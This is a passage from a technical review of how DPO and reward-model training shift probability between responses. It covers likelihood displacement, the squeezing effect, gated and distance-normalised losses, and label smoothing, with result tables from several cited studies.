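| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.75 | 6.44 | 6.70 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

With f at 0.95, perplexity on the chosen test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO, so the typical token of a chosen response had a probability of about 22 per cent instead of 5 per cent. The MT-Bench scores at that setting were no better than DPO's, so most of the displacement on this dataset was probably harmless, at least for what MT-Bench measures.

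DPO-Shift beat DPO in direct comparisons when f was close to 1. However, the judge in those comparisons had the dataset's reference answer and factored in how close each response was to it, which favours a method designed to stay near the chosen responses.

### Better samples

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute the chosen response's loss of probability to interactions between responses. They first analyse DPO as if updating one response did not affect the others. Under that assumption, a response gains probability when it wins a larger share of its comparisons than the model predicts. A chosen response that appears in only one pair has won its only comparison, so it should always gain probability.

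After one step on a single pair, they observed that the chosen response rose in probability, the rejected one fell, and a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also rose. After one step on the whole dataset, many chosen responses fell, which they attribute partly to similarities in meaning between responses. The single-prompt experiments of Razin and colleagues show that displacement doesn't require many pairs, but those runs lasted 100 steps instead of one.

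Kim, Bai and colleagues recommend including better responses in the data and training in rounds, with new responses and an updated reference model each time. New rounds should help because a response that gains probability by accident can appear in the next sample, where a judge can rate it lower. But within a single round, sampling from the model is not enough. The refusal experiment used the model's own answers and failed, while the gold pairs from other models worked, probably because they offered a clear contrast.

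### Displacement-resistant losses

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the penalty from which DPO is derived. The usual KL penalty sums t log t over every possible response, weighted by reference probability, where t is the response's trained probability divided by its reference probability. This sum is lowest when no probability has changed. But DPO's loss involves only the responses in the dataset, and they prove that the same loss also follows from a penalty that covers only those responses. For a single response, t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as any response in it, the best solution under this narrower penalty gives every response in the dataset at most 37 per cent of its reference probability.

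Pipano and colleagues prove that avoiding this requires a cost that is lowest at a ratio of 1 or more, but they don't prove that such a cost is sufficient. Their SquaredPO loss uses a cost of ½(log t)², which is lowest at exactly t = 1. The implicit reward becomes β × (log t)/t, so it falls much faster than DPO's as a response loses probability.

When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on TL;DR for four epochs with DPO, 99.63 per cent of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, only 4.21 per cent did; chosen responses still lost probability, but by less. The table shows how often a judge preferred each model's summaries to those of the starting model.

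| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline, but its summaries were barely better than those of the untrained model. Part of its stability may come from its updates shrinking early. At the β of 0.01 used here, lowering a rejected response's log-probability by 5 nats gives SquaredPO a margin of about 7, where the gradient weight is close to zero. DPO would have to widen the gap between the chosen and rejected responses by about 700 nats to reach the same margin. After one epoch, the two methods had nearly identical scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, so the benefit of resisting displacement appeared only with longer training.

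## What happens when an already unlikely response is pushed down further

Displacement through similar responses depends on the overlap between two gradients. Probability can also move for the simpler reason that the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so lowering one changes the others. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely token frees almost none for other tokens, but it can still move a lot of probability between tokens that appear in neither response.

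### One step on four tokens

A model turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. A gradient step against a rejected token lowers that token's logit by one minus its probability and raises each other token's logit by its own probability. The most likely token's logit therefore increases the most.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001, and the last one is the rejected token. A step of size 1 changes the logits by +0.6, +0.3, +0.099 and −0.999. The table shows the results after one step, after three steps, and after a single step against the top token instead.

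| Token | Before | One step against the last token | Three steps against the last token | One step against the top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.680 | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.252 | 0.116 | 0.441 |
| Third | 0.099 | 0.068 | 0.023 | 0.119 |
| Last | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 0.0011 |

After one step against the last token, the top token gains 0.080 in probability, but the rejected token loses less than 0.001. Nearly all of the gain comes from the second and third tokens, an effect called squeezing. A step against the top token has a much more intuitive result, since the other three tokens all gain.

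For a small step, the log-probability of any other token i changes in proportion to

p_i + p_r − S

where p_r is the rejected token's probability and S is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. In this example S is 0.46. When the last token is the rejected one, only the top token exceeds that threshold. When the top token is the rejected one, its own 0.6 is enough to put every other token above it. S is small when the model spreads its probability evenly and close to 1 when the model is nearly certain, so squeezing gets worse as the model becomes more confident and as the rejected token becomes less likely.

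A preference pair also pushes the chosen token up. If both tokens follow the same text, the two pushes cancel on every other logit, so only the chosen logit rises and only the rejected logit falls. With the second token as the chosen one, a step of size 1 gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.54, 0.065 and 0.0002. The chosen token gains probability, and the first token, previously the most likely, loses it. This agrees with the proof by Razin and colleagues that a one-token chosen response never loses probability if the hidden embedding stays fixed. But after the first word on which two longer responses differ, their tokens follow different text, so the pushes no longer cancel exactly. How much squeezing DPO causes then depends on how much a change in one context affects the model's predictions in others.

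### How an update spreads to other responses

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, gave squeezing its name and studied how training on one response changes the probabilities of others. (The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025.) They approximate the effect of a single update as a product:

change in log-probabilities = −(step size) × A × K × G

G is the push that the loss puts on the logits of the training text. K measures how much the gradients for that text overlap with the gradients for the text being observed, so it is large when the network processes the two in similar ways. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, which depend on the model's current prediction. The paper's simplest example uses handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 makes the model slightly more likely to label an image of a 9 as a 4, because the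 network processes the two images similarly. The approximation holds for small steps and is most useful if K changes slowly during training.

Two parts of the squeezing effect have been proved for a softmax classifier with fixed features. A training step against one class always lowers that class's probability and always raises the probability of whichever other class was most likely. The remaining classes follow a general trend, but it isn't guaranteed.

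A classifier with 50 classes illustrates how the effect of pushing one class down depends on the starting probabilities. When all classes started near 0.02, a training step that lowered one class spread its lost probability evenly over the rest. When a handful of classes started out more likely than the others, lowering the most likely class raised the rest of that handful. Lowering a class with a probability of roughly 10⁻⁵ instead raised only the most likely class and reduced even the others in the handful. The pattern was clearer with 1,000 classes, and language models often have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens.

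### Where the probability went in real models

Ren and Sutherland then ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and on 5,000 from UltraFeedback, using Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of up to 1.8 billion. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of several kinds of response, including the chosen and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, answers to other prompts, and the chosen response with its words shuffled.

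The relative changes matched what the decomposition predicts. The probability of the rejected response fell faster than that of its rephrasings, the probability of the chosen response fell more slowly than that of its rephrasings, and rephrasings of rejected responses fell faster than rephrasings of chosen ones. But almost all the tracked text eventually became less likely, including text unrelated to the pair.

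Ren and Sutherland looked for the missing probability by adding up the log-probability of the model's top token at each position of the chosen response. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. If the responses averaged 100 tokens, the typical top token's probability would have risen from about 0.32 to 0.53. Supervised fine-tuning produced a smaller rise, from −130 to −90, in the log-probability of the chosen responses it trained on.

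This is good evidence that the predictions became more concentrated, but it doesn't show that any particular response became more likely. The top tokens at successive positions may not form a sensible sentence, because the model predicts each one from the earlier words of the chosen response, not from its own earlier predictions. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the concentration could explain why models trained with DPO sometimes repeat phrases.

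The probabilities of other responses also fell faster during DPO when the researchers had first done longer supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. This fits the softmax arithmetic, since longer fine-tuning makes the model more confident and the rejected responses less likely.

### Why the gradient weight does not prevent squeezing

Ren and Sutherland themselves note that DPO's gradient weight should limit the problem, because it shrinks as a pair becomes better separated. A pair with an extremely unlikely rejected response looks well separated, so one might expect it to have little influence.

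Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, however unlikely its rejected response already is. At β = 0.1, the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses has to widen by 20 nats before the weight drops to 0.12. Squeezing depends on how unlikely the rejected tokens currently are, which the starting weight does not reflect.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured how quickly this protection develops. They trained Pythia-410M with DPO on HH-RLHF and computed the average gradient weight on held-out pairs. After 4,500 training examples, it had fallen by only 43.5 per cent. For Qwen1.5-7B, it fell by 16.2 per cent.

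Squeezing can occur whether or not the model ranks the pair correctly by likelihood. If the chosen response has a log-probability of −250 and the rejected one −200, the model ranks the pair incorrectly, but many of the rejected tokens may still be very unlikely. Correctly ranked pairs probably have unlikely rejected tokens more often, at least when the two responses have similar lengths.

### Does the rejected gradient grow as the response becomes unlikely?

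Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, argue that DPO's loss acts on the rejected response much more strongly than on the chosen one, and increasingly so as training continues. They divide each response's current probability by its reference probability. With x_c for the chosen ratio and x_r for the rejected ratio, the DPO loss becomes

loss = −log( x_c^β / (x_c^β + x_r^β) )

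Let x_c and x_r be the ratios of the trained model's probability to the reference model's for the chosen and rejected responses. In magnitude, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to x_c is x_r / x_c times its derivative with respect to x_r. This factor is below 1 once the reward margin is positive, and it approaches zero as the pair separates. Researchers who analyzed these derivatives conclude that DPO mainly teaches the model what a poor response looks like and does too little to teach it what a good one looks like.

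The calculus is correct, but the result depends on which variable we differentiate with respect to. Gradient descent updates the network's parameters, which determine the logits, and never steps directly in probabilities. This choice makes a large difference even in a small example with one-token responses and β = 0.1. The chosen token has risen from a reference probability of 0.45 to 0.9, and the rejected one has fallen from 0.1 to 0.001, so x_c is 2 and x_r is 0.01.

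| Derivative taken with respect to | Size for chosen | Size for rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio | 0.019 | 3.7 |
| Log-probability | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Logit, both tokens after the same text | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Logit, tokens after different texts | 0.004 | 0.037 |

The 200-fold difference in the first row disappears in the second. Converting a derivative from probability to log-probability means multiplying it by the probability, which cancels the factor that made the rejected side grow. Both responses then get β times the gradient weight, as in the original gradient formula.

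A smaller asymmetry remains in the last row, where each token's push is also multiplied by one minus its probability. The chosen token's probability is already 0.9, so this factor reduces its push to a tenth. For the rejected token, the factor rises from 0.5 to almost 1 as the probability falls from 0.5 toward zero, and it cannot exceed 1. Meanwhile, the gradient weight shrinks as the margin grows. The rejected gradient therefore does not grow without limit when it is taken with respect to the logits.

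There is still a difference that is relevant to squeezing. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the chosen token weakens as that token approaches certainty, but the push against a rejected token does not weaken in a similar way as its probability approaches zero. Only the gradient weight reduces that push, and the weight does not depend on how unlikely the token was to begin with.

Feng and colleagues left experimental validation to later work. Part of their argument assumes that the chosen response becomes more likely than under the reference model, but in many DPO runs it becomes less likely. They also predict that the rejected response's likelihood changes more than the chosen one's. This often happens in practice, but overlapping gradients can explain it without the ratio argument.

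### Making rejected responses more likely first

If squeezing comes from pushing down unlikely responses, raising their probability before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this with Qwen1.5-1.8B on HH-RLHF. In the supervised stage, they trained one model on the chosen responses alone and another on both the chosen and rejected responses. They then ran identical DPO training on each and had two AI judges compare their answers to 1,000 test questions. The table shows how often the judges preferred the model that had also seen the rejected responses.

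| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Training on worse answers made the model slightly worse at first but better after DPO. The model's top-token probabilities also rose less during DPO, as the theory predicts. The two judges' estimates of the benefit differed a good deal, and both rated four epochs of DPO above six. The comparison excluded degenerate answers, such as repeated phrases, which would have been the most direct sign of squeezing in the output.

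The extra fine-tuning also gave the model twice as many examples, so squeezing may not explain the whole improvement. In the coding experiment by Cai and colleagues, unlikely rejected answers worked slightly better than likely ones, which is some evidence against squeezing being harmful. But their models trained for only one epoch, which may be too short for squeezing to do much damage.

Sampling responses from the model itself should also reduce squeezing, because a model tends to sample tokens to which it assigns high probability. However, such sampling did not prevent the loss of refusals in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains on new responses in every iteration, and defines a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

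### Weakening the push on unlikely responses

Mouiche and Bahi act on the rejected response during DPO. They multiply its implicit reward by a gate, g, which falls as the response becomes less likely:

g = σ(50 × (s − τ))

In the sequence-level version, s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities and τ is 0.10. A response with a mean of 0.2 keeps 99 per cent of its downward push, one at 0.1 keeps half, and one at 0.05 keeps about 8 per cent. A second version sets s to the tenth percentile of the token probabilities and τ to 0.005, so that a few very unlikely tokens can be enough to reduce the push.

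On Pythia-410M with HH-RLHF, ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.90 and of rejected responses by 26.35, while the total for the model's top tokens rose by 5.85. The table compares this run with several alternatives, with all changes measured relative to the fine-tuned starting model.

| Method | Change in gap | Change in chosen | Change in unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
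| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on both responses | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gated DPO, sequence level | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gated DPO, tenth percentile | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Both gated versions kept about 60 per cent of DPO's gain in the gap between chosen and rejected responses, and almost eliminated the drops in probability elsewhere. Fine-tuning on both responses first helped much less in this test, reducing the drop for unrelated responses but not for chosen ones.

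The gate also lets easy pairs influence training for longer. If the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 40 nats, the chosen response's hasn't changed and β is 0.1, ordinary DPO has a margin of 4 and gives the pair a weight of 0.018. A gate of 0.44 reduces the margin used in the loss to 1.75 and raises the weight to 0.15, so training on the pair keeps raising the chosen response's probability for longer. On Pythia-410M, gating cut the decline in the average weight from 43.5 per cent to about 25 per cent. The model's probabilities looked healthier even though easy pairs kept more of their influence. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that continued training on such pairs is harmful in itself.

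It's less clear that the gate works by detecting unlikely responses. At its default settings, the tenth-percentile gate can never fall below 0.44, yet it did about as well for the chosen responses as the sequence-level gate, which can fall below 0.01. Cutting the rejected term by about half for every response might therefore have much the same effect. Mouiche and Bahi note that weakening the rejected term also reduces the ordinary displacement caused by overlapping gradients. The rise in chosen probability is therefore weaker evidence about squeezing than the changes in top tokens and unrelated text.

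The drop in the chosen response's log-probability varied widely across models. On HH-RLHF, it was 6.24 nats with Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 with LLaMA-7B. The small drop may be only weak evidence that LLaMA-7B resists squeezing, because DPO widened its gap between chosen and rejected responses by less than 1 nat and so had barely changed the model. All four models in the study date from 2024 or earlier and have between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters.

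The evaluation consists mostly of log-likelihoods. To assess the quality of actual answers, Mouiche and Bahi used 30 held-out UltraFeedback prompts and two AI judges, GPT-4 and GPT-5.4. Gated versions won between 52.0 and 68.7 per cent of the time in all 32 comparisons, but these comparisons are far from independent because they reuse the same 30 prompts. The study includes no standard benchmarks, so it is unclear whether squeezing of this size reduces a model's abilities.

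### Easy negatives in vision-language models

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* makes the most direct connection between squeezing and easy data. It defines easy negatives as rejected responses to which the model gives almost no probability, and argues that they can have a negligible loss but a large, badly directed gradient. For DPO, the first half of that description limits the second, because

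gradient weight = 1 − e^(−loss)

A pair with a loss of 0.01 has a weight of about 0.01. A pair can still have a large weight when its rejected response is very unlikely, but then its loss isn't negligible. The dangerous pairs are those with an already unlikely rejected response and a small reward margin.

The proposed remedy, CW-DPO, resembles the gate. It multiplies the rejected term by a "cooling weight" that shrinks as the rejected response's average log-probability per token falls. It also changes the supervised stage to keep rejected responses from becoming too unlikely before DPO starts. The experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model than those in the other squeezing studies.

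In one test, the researchers trained on 10,000 simple image-captioning examples and examined predictions on 1,000 others. After ordinary DPO, the top token often had more than 80 per cent of the probability, compared with 50 to 60 per cent after CW-DPO. The extra confidence was largely unjustified. Calibration error, the average mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.12 to 0.25 with DPO and stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 with CW-DPO.

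The next table gives scores on captioning and on two broader tests of reasoning about images. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches those written by people.

| Training | COCO captions (CIDEr) | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 136.5 | 71.8 | 86.2 |
| Ordinary DPO | 136.9 | 71.1 | 84.9 |
| CW-DPO | 142.6 | 74.6 | 89.6 |
| CW-DPO with a fixed cooling weight | 141.5 | 73.6 | 88.3 |
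| CW-DPO without the smoothed supervised stage | 137.6 | 71.8 | 86.3 |
| CW-DPO with extremely easy negatives left in | 137.4 | 73.4 | 87.4 |

According to the abstract, the cooling weight is the main source of the improvement, but the ablations don't support this. Replacing it with a fixed value lowered the score on each test by only about 1 point. Leaving in the extremely easy negatives lowered the score on captions by 5.2 points, which is the best evidence in the study that such examples do harm.

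That result is puzzling, though, because if the cooling weight was still active, it should already have removed nearly all of the push against those responses, leaving mainly the push that raises the chosen caption. So the harm may have come from something other than squeezing. In the main experiments, GPT-4o produced the rejected captions by making minimal changes to good ones. These pairs share most of their text, so displacement through similar responses is a plausible alternative explanation for DPO's weaker scores.

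## What happens to correctly ranked pairs in reward-model training

Displacement and squeezing both move probability from one text to another. A reward model trains on the same pairs as DPO, with a loss of the same form, but it outputs scores, and raising one response's score doesn't require lowering another's. Any harm from continued training on easy pairs must therefore have a different cause. It would appear as inflated scores, poor calibration, or bad guidance for a language model later trained against the scores.

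Reward-model training uses no reference model, so a pair is correctly ranked whenever its reward margin is above zero. Developers usually initialize the score layer with random values, so margins start close to zero and any clearly positive margin develops during training.

### The distance between two responses

As in DPO, the sigmoid weight on a pair shrinks as its margin grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the usual account, calling this "implicit hard-example mining" because training concentrates on pairs the model hasn't yet separated. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) show in *When Distance Distracts* that this account leaves out a second factor.

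The score layer computes a response's reward as w·h + b, where h is the network's final hidden state. For a pair with margin m, the score layer's gradient has a length of exactly

σ(−m) × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖

The second factor is the representation distance between the two responses. For the whole network, Xie and colleagues prove an upper bound:

length of gradient ≤ σ(−m) × k × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖

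Here k depends on the score layer and on how smooth the network is. The bound assumes that when two responses have similar hidden states, a parameter change affects those states similarly.

Suppose the model ranks one pair correctly, with a margin of 2 and a distance of 10, and misranks another, with a margin of −0.5 and a distance of 1. Leaving out k, the correct pair pulls with a strength of 0.119 × 10 = 1.19 and the misranked pair with 0.622 × 1 = 0.62. The correct pair would pull harder than the misranked pair does now until its margin reached about 2.7.

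An upper bound allows large gradients for distant pairs but doesn't guarantee them, so the measurements matter more than the proof. Xie and colleagues measured the correlation between the distance and the length of the margin's gradient. It was 0.93 for gemma-2b-it. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 a little later. They also grouped pairs with nearly equal margins and found that, within each group, more distant pairs had longer gradients.

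On RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the shortest gradients on average and the smallest distances. Many of these pairs differ by a single mistake. In one, the correct Go program checks whether a candidate factor is prime, while the wrong one checks the original number. In another, the wrong answer only differs by giving a grade of "E+" where the task asks for "E". A safety pair may instead contain a refusal and a harmful answer, which share almost no text.

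This supports the premise that correctly ranked pairs can take a large share of the update, at least in reward models. But distance isn't the same as ease of ranking, since a capable judge might rank the two Go programs as easily as the refusal and the harmful answer. Xie and colleagues measured the lengths of gradients but not their directions, so gradients from distant pairs may partly cancel.

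### Correcting for distance

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

(running average distance) / (this pair's distance)

If the average distance is 5, the correct pair in the example gets a multiplier of 0.5 and the misranked pair gets 5. Their pulls become 0.60 and 3.11, and the ratio now depends only on the pairs' margins.

Xie and colleagues trained two small 2024 models on 80,000 pairs from each of two datasets. The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench, with the other three categories averaged.

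| Model and training data | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Other categories, ordinary loss | Other categories, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.7 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 79.0 | 79.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 84.7 | 83.8 |

NormBT's gain on Reasoning averages 5.3 points. A repeat with five random seeds and 40,000 pairs gave a gain of 5.16 ± 2.13 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Among the RewardBench pairs on which the two models disagreed, NormBT's extra correct answers were concentrated in pairs with small distances.

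The other categories hardly changed, which suggests that distant pairs did harm mainly by reducing the influence of close pairs on training. If the model had instead been overfitting to distant pairs, reducing their weight should have improved accuracy on unseen distant pairs. On RM-Bench, NormBT raised accuracy on hard pairs from 29.5 to 32.5 per cent and lowered it on easy pairs from 84.6 to 83.8 per cent.

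Some of the gain may have little to do with rebalancing. Gradient clipping only caps the length of each batch's update, yet it raised Gemma's Reasoning score to 78.0, achieving about half of NormBT's improvement. Xie and colleagues also used plain gradient descent with momentum, which is more sensitive than AdamW to the overall size of the gradients. But AdamW doesn't rebalance the pairs within a batch, so switching to it should not remove the bias.

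The NormBT paper tested guidance by having each reward model pick the best of up to 402 answers to a prompt. A larger reward model consistently gave higher scores to NormBT's picks, but the paper did not train a language model against the scores. NormBT is also risky with noisy data, because the distance between near-duplicate responses is small too, so it amplifies their labels even when the labels are arbitrary.

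### How margins grow inside the model

Representation distance changes during training. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, write the margin as

margin = ‖w‖ × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖ × cos ψ

where ψ is the angle between the score layer's vector and the difference between the hidden states. They found that ‖w‖ stays near its starting value of 1. The margin can therefore widen only if the hidden states move apart or their difference lines up better with w. Over one epoch, the average distance grew steadily, and a minority of pairs moved much further apart than the rest.

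When the two members of a pair move apart, the larger distance factor strengthens the pair's pull, but the wider margin weakens it by reducing the weight. The table shows both effects for a correctly ranked pair with ‖w‖ = 1 and a fixed cosine of 0.2.

| Distance | Margin | Gradient weight | Weight × distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.27 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.12 | 1.19 |
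| 20 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 8 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |

A pair's influence on training peaks at a margin of about 1.3 and then fades quickly. Pairs that are far apart can dominate for part of a run, but those that keep moving apart in the right direction eventually lose their influence.

Hong and colleagues argue that uneven growth in the length of the hidden states is the main cause of over-optimisation. A reward model over-optimises, in their sense, when it improves on its training prompts but stops improving on new prompts or on responses from unfamiliar models. This is closer to overfitting as defined earlier. To test their claim, they trained reward models on 51,200 UltraFeedback pairs labelled by ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, and measured how well each model's rankings agreed with ArmoRM's when both the prompts and the models writing the responses were new. In the table, 1 means perfect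 agreement and 0 means none.

| Reward model | Ordinary loss | Hinge loss | Extra push on scores | Batch penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.507 | 0.513 | 0.494 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.556 | 0.520 | 0.557 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.585 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.587 | 0.569 | 0.556 | 0.611 |

The hinge loss is the most direct test of whether easy pairs do harm, because it stops training on well-separated pairs. It raised agreement slightly in two models, made no real difference in a third, and lowered agreement in the fourth. On new prompts with familiar response models, it did worse than the ordinary loss in three of the four, so stopping training on separated pairs did not reliably help. Pushing chosen scores further above zero and rejected scores further below zero lowered agreement every time, which suggests that extreme scores hurt.

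Hong and colleagues' own method is a batch penalty called BSR, which adds the square of the batch's average reward to the loss, multiplied by a small constant. The penalty's gradient is the same for every reward in the batch, although Hong and colleagues describe it as proportional to each response's own reward. BSR therefore can't directly narrow any pair's margin. For example, rewards of +10 and −10 cancel in the average despite the wide gap between them. Its benefit probably comes from stopping all the rewards from drifting together. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, BSR left Gemma's RewardBench average unchanged.

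Hong and colleagues next trained a language model with reinforcement learning against each kind of reward model. With the ordinary reward model, the reward kept rising, but ArmoRM's score for the same answers levelled off in the second half of training, which is over-optimisation in the usual sense. With BSR, ArmoRM's score continued to rise.

In a further test with 8-billion-parameter reward models, a stronger BSR penalty raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 47.8 to 55.7 per cent but lowered accuracy on its easy pairs from 88.4 to 81.9, leaving the overall score at about 70. This may be worthwhile, since RM-Bench's developers found that hard accuracy best predicts how well a language model trained with the reward model will perform, while easy accuracy predicts almost nothing. A language model trained with a milder-penalty reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 9.0 per cent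 on AlpacaEval 2, against 8.4 with the ordinary reward model, and its answers were 39 per cent shorter. But the ordinary reward model was a published one trained by other researchers, so differences in training could explain part of these results.

### When one comparison counts as certainty

Reward-model developers often stop after one epoch because the loss on unseen pairs tends to rise afterwards. Stopping this early is still common with larger models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tested longer training for a 72-billion-parameter reward model and got the best results from a single epoch.

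In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) attribute the rise to uneven data. They imagine three possible answers with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and a dataset that compares answer 1 with answer 2 a thousand times but with answer 3 only once.

| Comparison | True reward difference | Likely outcome | Difference after fitting fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, a thousand times | 1 | about 731 wins to 269 | about 1 |
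| 1 and 3, once | 1 | answer 1 wins (73% chance) | +∞ |
| 1 and 3, once | 1 | answer 3 wins (27% chance) | −∞ |

The infinite values arise because the loss treats a single label as certain. Answer 1 is better than each of the others by the same amount, so the two comparisons are equally easy. They differ only in the number of votes, and the thousand conflicting votes keep the difference between answers 1 and 2 finite.

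Their theorem shows that for any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a problem with three answers where, with probability at least 0.09, fitting the data fully can make the loss on new comparisons arbitrarily high. In the proof, each comparison involves answer 3 with probability 1/n. The probability of exactly one such comparison is at least 0.36, and the worse answer wins it with probability at least 0.26, so the probability of both is at least 0.09.

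That figure understates the problem with the loss. When answer 1 wins the single comparison, the fitted model gives answer 3 no chance of winning, although answer 3 would win 27 per cent of the time. The loss on new comparisons is then infinite too, even though the model ranks the pair correctly. A language model trained against the scores would choose the wrong answer only when answer 3 wins the single comparison, because it would then always produce answer 3.

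Zhu and colleagues also show why short training helps. If all scores start equal, one gradient step gives each answer a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. That difference is about 462 for answer 1, −462 for answer 2, and either 1 or −1 for answer 3. Answer 3 therefore stays far below answer 1 whichever way its only comparison went. In a real network, similar pairs can have the same effect as repeated comparisons, but the toy problem gives each answer its own separate score and leaves this out.

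Their method, also called Iterative Data Smoothing, moves each label towards the model's own prediction after every epoch:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × σ(margin)

At β = 0.7, the value in their network experiments, a pair with a margin of 2 after the first epoch gets a label of 0.92. Its target margin is now 2.4 instead of infinity, and the loss gradient on its margin drops to 30 per cent of its previous size. A pair with a margin of −2 gets a label of 0.38, which favours the rejected response. This is useful if the original label was wrong but harmful if the pair was merely hard. The labels also have to change slowly enough, because the process settles only when every answer has the same score.

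On HH-RLHF, with labels from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, reward models with up to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two epochs of ordinary training. With Iterative Data Smoothing, the loss on unseen pairs kept falling. When Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model against scores from the ordinary reward model, its true reward fell after a few thousand steps, whereas it kept rising with the smoothed version. On TL;DR, ordinary training barely reduced accuracy on unseen pairs, yet the language model still ended up clearly worse. A reward model's scores can therefore be a poor training signal even when they rank most pairs correctly.

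### Label smoothing and margin terms

Label smoothing uses a fixed soft label from the start. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, show that it is equivalent to adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

loss = −log σ(m) + ε × m

where ε is the probability assigned to the wrong order. The penalty pushes every margin down with the same strength, ε.

Margin terms usually have the opposite effect on pairs that are easy for a judge. One version sets a target based on the difference between the judge's ratings and subtracts it from the reward margin inside the sigmoid. Another multiplies the pair's loss. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scheme that multiplies the loss by 1 for responses of equal quality, 3 for adjacent quality levels, and 10 for a good response paired with a bad one. Where no ratings exist, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over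 Preferences* proposes asking annotators which of two pairs shows the stronger preference.

The table gives the push on a pair's margin under each method. Negative values narrow the margin.

| Reward margin | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Target of 3 | Multiplier of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 8.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 1.2 |
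| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.2 |

Label smoothing weakens each pair's update by the same amount up to a margin of 2.2. Xie and colleagues describe this as true of every pair, but beyond that margin the update changes direction. A target margin of 3 makes the update from a pair at margin 2 six times as large. Replacing the distances in the earlier example with multipliers of 10 and 1 gives exactly the same result, and the correctly ranked pair outweighs the misranked one by 1.19 to 0.62.

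They compared these losses on Gemma 2B and Unified-Feedback, with and without the correction for distance. The figures are average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Loss | Without NormBT | With NormBT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Label smoothing | 70.0 | 73.5 |
| Target inside the sigmoid | 71.2 | 72.3 |
| Multiplier | 72.5 | 73.4 |

Label smoothing restrains easy pairs more than any other method here, but it gave the worst result when used alone. Xie and colleagues suggest that it weakens the already small updates from close pairs. The second column supports this explanation, since smoothing barely hurt the results once they corrected for distance. Wang and colleagues found smoothing very helpful, but their model reads both responses together and predicts the letter of the better one. It therefore has no separate hidden states to compare, which may be why the results differ.

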